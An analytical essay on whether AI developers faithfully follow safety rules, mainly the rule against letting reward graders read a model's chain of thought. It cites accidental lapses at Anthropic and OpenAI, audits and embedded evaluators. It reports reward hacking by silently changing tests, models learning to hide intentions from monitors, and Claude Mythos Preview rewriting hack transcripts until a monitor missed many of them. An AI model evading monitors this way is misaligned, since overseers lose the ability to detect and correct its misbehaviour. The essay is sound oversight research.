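A developer can adopt a sound control proposal in good faith and still fail to follow it. In debate training, for example, an engineer might forget the 150-word limit on critiques. Somebody might also cheat, but the best-documented lapses so far were accidents.

### A rule about written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep this text away from whatever assigns the rewards during reinforcement learning, which may be a program or another language model acting as a grader. To see why, suppose a developer rewards a model for getting a piece of software to pass its tests:

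1. The model writes that it can't fix the software, so it will change the tests instead.
2. A grader that reads this gives the model a low score.
3. The model could now score better by fixing the software, or by changing the tests without writing down its plan.
4. If changing the tests silently is easier, training strengthens that habit, and the developer loses the evidence that would have exposed it.

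A grader that never sees the reasoning gives the model no such motive to hide its plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may therefore contain information that developers train a model's outputs not to display, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that people or software can block or review the action.

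An experiment described in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) supports this. GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, while o3-mini worked on programming tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the agents became more capable and better aligned when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained only lightly against it, which gives developers a reason to break the rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training against the reasoning substantially reduces what monitors can learn from it. A developer might therefore be pleased with the early results and discover much later that the reasoning has become less informative.

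### How developers broke the rule by mistake

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

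Redwood Research counts two earlier lapses at Anthropic. A separate error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning to oversight, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

OpenAI made a similar mistake by letting graders see some models' reasoning during training. It found several affected models when it built a system to detect this automatically and ran it over past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (attempts at tasks) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before this came out, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Outsiders had no good way to detect the problem, and OpenAI found it only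 by searching for it.

Redwood thinks that Anthropic could have found its largest lapse by having someone inspect the exact input to the reward code in 100 random samples. If a fraction q of episodes is affected, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Lapse | Share affected | Chance of finding it in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
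| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises exposed reasoning as a fault, which requires somebody to have explained the rule. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes. If it changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. It guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking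 all of them.

Developers can depart from a proposal's specification in testing as well as in training. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. An evaluation's design includes limits on what the model can reach, so a developer who sets those limits wrongly is running a different evaluation from the one that was approved.

### How much harm the lapse at OpenAI did

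OpenAI looked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and by tracking monitorability, a measure of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, over the affected part of training. Neither check showed a noticeable effect. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the retrained version had the same monitorability score.

The author of Redwood's review mostly agreed with OpenAI, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the lapse had raised about deploying the models. The rest comes from effects too rare for either test to detect. Suppose that the model mentioned a hidden wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning its wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.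 The share of all trajectories involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a slip, but its argument doesn't depend much on this. Even a tiny share of a very large training run might be more training than researchers have used in most experiments on this question. Outsiders can't work out whether it was, because the size of OpenAI's training runs is a commercial secret.

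The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the lapse taught the models to omit this or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable if undisclosed facts would support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people. Better experiments might narrow the gap between these two assessments, and so would letting someone else look at the records.

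### What different checks can see

Checking the rule about graders requires access to the code that assigns rewards and to a sample of its inputs. Four kinds of check are in use or planned, and they involve very different levels of access.

| Check | What the checker can see | When it happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | In principle, everything | Before and during training | Faults that nobody has the job of finding |
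| Safety case required before training continues | The argument and evidence that staff put together | Before a training run or the next stage | Mistakes that the staff don't know about |
| Annual audit in Illinois | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Once a year, from 2028 at the earliest | Practices that the developer's safety framework doesn't cover |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, code, data and staff | During engagements of weeks or months | Anything outside the agreed scope |

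**Internal review.** Anthropic examines training tasks before using them and monitors episodes during training. It found and fixed many faults in the tasks for Mythos Preview this way but missed others. To test the monitoring, Anthropic ran a key part of it on realistic examples of reward hacking. For about 90% of the examples, the monitor detected the hack often enough to rate it a severe problem. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. A single attempt brought none below the threshold for a severe problem, but up to ten rounds of rewriting, in which Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning, brought about 40% below it.

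Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train its models against this monitor, so they don't get the practice that the test allows. That is a fair point, but it depends on Anthropic having kept the monitor out of training. Anthropic had also meant to keep the reasoning out of training, and failed. A similar mistake with the monitor would weaken both the monitor and the argument for trusting it.

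**Safety cases.** In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI had held back its largest planned run in August for similar reasons. It wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

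OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The main advantage of this approach is that the company can find a fault before it has trained on it. But OpenAI's own staff still write the documents, and they could have sincerely stated in 2025 that graders didn't see the reasoning. Such a statement is worth little without a result from something like the automated scan. The people in charge also have to be willing to stop when the result is bad, which Berg would call human corrigibility.

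**Audits.** Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and also assesses the developer's internal controls. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the developer must hand over unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law, though it can set security and confidentiality conditions.

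That is good access in principle, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework doesn't mention graders, an auditor might have no reason to look at them, except perhaps as part of the internal controls. A promise in the framework to use debate would give the auditor something much more definite to check. An annual audit can also come too late to affect a model, because developers now release several models a year.

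**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already run a small trial. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

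OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
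- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broader survey, and the two are still negotiating the scope of another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

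Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer trial. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee said. But Zvi points out that the evaluators don't have employee-level access. They can't read the company's Slack messages, they can talk only to certain people, and their engagements are short. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

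Zvi's most important criticism for fidelity is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is true of their stated aims, but Apollo may end up checking some of those practices anyway. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers.
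2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect any reasoning about subverting the developers.

Apollo is assessing versions of all four at OpenAI. To assess the last properly, it needs to find out whether graders ever saw the reasoning, and OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant training data and records of changes made during training. Outside evaluators have already helped explain one lapse of this kind. Redwood credits METR, together with Anthropic, with clarifying what had happened to Opus 4.

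### Diagnosing a failure

When something goes wrong, the obvious temptation is to blame the safeguard, or else to blame the people who ran it. Four questions help to locate the fault:

| Question | If the answer is unfavourable | What needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Was the safeguard in place? | The developer hadn't adopted it. | The implementation proposal |
| Was it as specified? | The developer adopted it but did something else. | Procedures and checks |
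| Did its assumptions hold? | The safeguard was outside the conditions it was designed for. | The specification, or the choice of safeguard |
| Did the harm occur anyway? | The safeguard failed under the right conditions. | The estimate of its effectiveness |

An investigator should answer all four questions, because one failure can hide another. The last question needs care, because a safeguard that works 90% of the time will fail one time in ten even if nobody misjudged it. And if a safeguard was missing but no harm followed, the developer may just have been lucky, or something else may have prevented the harm.

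**Graders at Anthropic.** Anthropic had a policy of not training against the model's reasoning by the time it trained Mythos Preview. It is less clear whether it had adopted this policy for Opus 4, since it apparently hadn't settled its priorities. The policy wasn't carried out as specified, because reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of episodes.

The rule also depends on a model's reasoning revealing its intentions when nobody grades it, which is in doubt because training can put pressure on the reasoning in other ways. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes think in the answer itself, which graders see, and what they learn there may carry over to the reasoning.

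Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. They studied how well models can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that predict text more accurately after pretraining, and some with changed architectures, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that its newest model already evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, though monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular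 attempts at sabotage.

Nobody has traced any harm to the lapse, and Redwood doesn't consider the affected models very dangerous. Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable general way to detect harmful intentions, and it relied little on that method in its risk report. The lapse was therefore a definite failure to follow the rule, and the assumption behind the rule is also getting weaker. Better software would prevent such lapses, but a developer that followed the rule perfectly would still need other ways to detect misbehaviour.

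OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. OpenAI already had pre-deployment tests as a safeguard. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone ran the tests badly, although OpenAI is the only source for this.

The assumption that the tests covered the ways the model might misbehave was wrong. A model that keeps trying for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and employees saw kinds of failure that the tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access.

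Running the old tests more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations do call for more care, because even a perfectly designed test must be set up correctly.

### Whether safety depends on the setting

All of this assumes that people can judge a control proposal separately from where it is used. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a closely related assumption, that safety is something a model has by itself. They compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think companies make this assumption when they invest heavily in attacking their own models before release, and policy-makers make it when they look for a threshold of computing power above which models become dangerous.

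Suppose a model writes an email asking an employee to reset a password. The text may be identical whether the sender works for the company's help desk or wants to steal an account, so inspecting the model or the email could not establish that the request is safe. If this is true of AI generally, a figure such as 0.9 for a proposal's effectiveness if used is meaningless unless we know where the proposal would be used and by whom.

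Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a program that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside it is, and whatever its internal reasoning, the program can only classify pictures of food. It is safe because an engineer restricted its output. The example is sound, but it is an easy case because two possible answers leave almost no room for harm. In the debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the agent returns something like a research paper, which could contain sabotage. Restricting the output enough to remove that danger would probably also remove its usefulness.

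*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in the rules for its use, so excluding either kind is a mistake. That seems right, and control proposals in Berg's broad sense already include both kinds, among them boxing, which does not change the model itself.

A more direct reply is to write the setting into the specification. Safety cases already do this because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes, they concern deployment in a given context. The debate sketch even specifies the isolated data centre where the agent works. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to a general claim that debate is safe, but not to a claim about debate under those conditions. If the company later connected the agent to the internet, it would break the specification without changing the model.

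This reply works only to the extent that the developer controls where and how the AI is used. A company can confine an agent to its own data centre. But if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run the model for any purpose, so the specification would have to cover every possible use. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in this case, and safeguards against misuse have to come largely from elsewhere, such as the email filter that catches the fake password request.

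If several of a developer's teams can each accidentally expose a model's reasoning to the reward code, a safety engineer might consider the rule against doing so badly designed, even if it works perfectly whenever people follow it. Redwood suggests changing the infrastructure to make the mistake harder to make. For example, shared software could remove the reasoning before any reward code receives its input.

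Suppose that the rule prevents the bad outcome 80% of the time when the company follows it, and never when the company breaks it. If staff have to remember the rule, the company follows it with probability 0.6. If the software enforces it, the probability is 0.95. The chance of preventing the bad outcome is then

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with memory alone, and 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 with the software.

Someone who judged only effectiveness if used would rate the two versions equally, so designers have good reason to estimate fidelity before they settle on a design. Keeping the two estimates separate is still useful, because the company couldn't tell from the combined figure of 0.48 alone whether it needed a better rule or better software.
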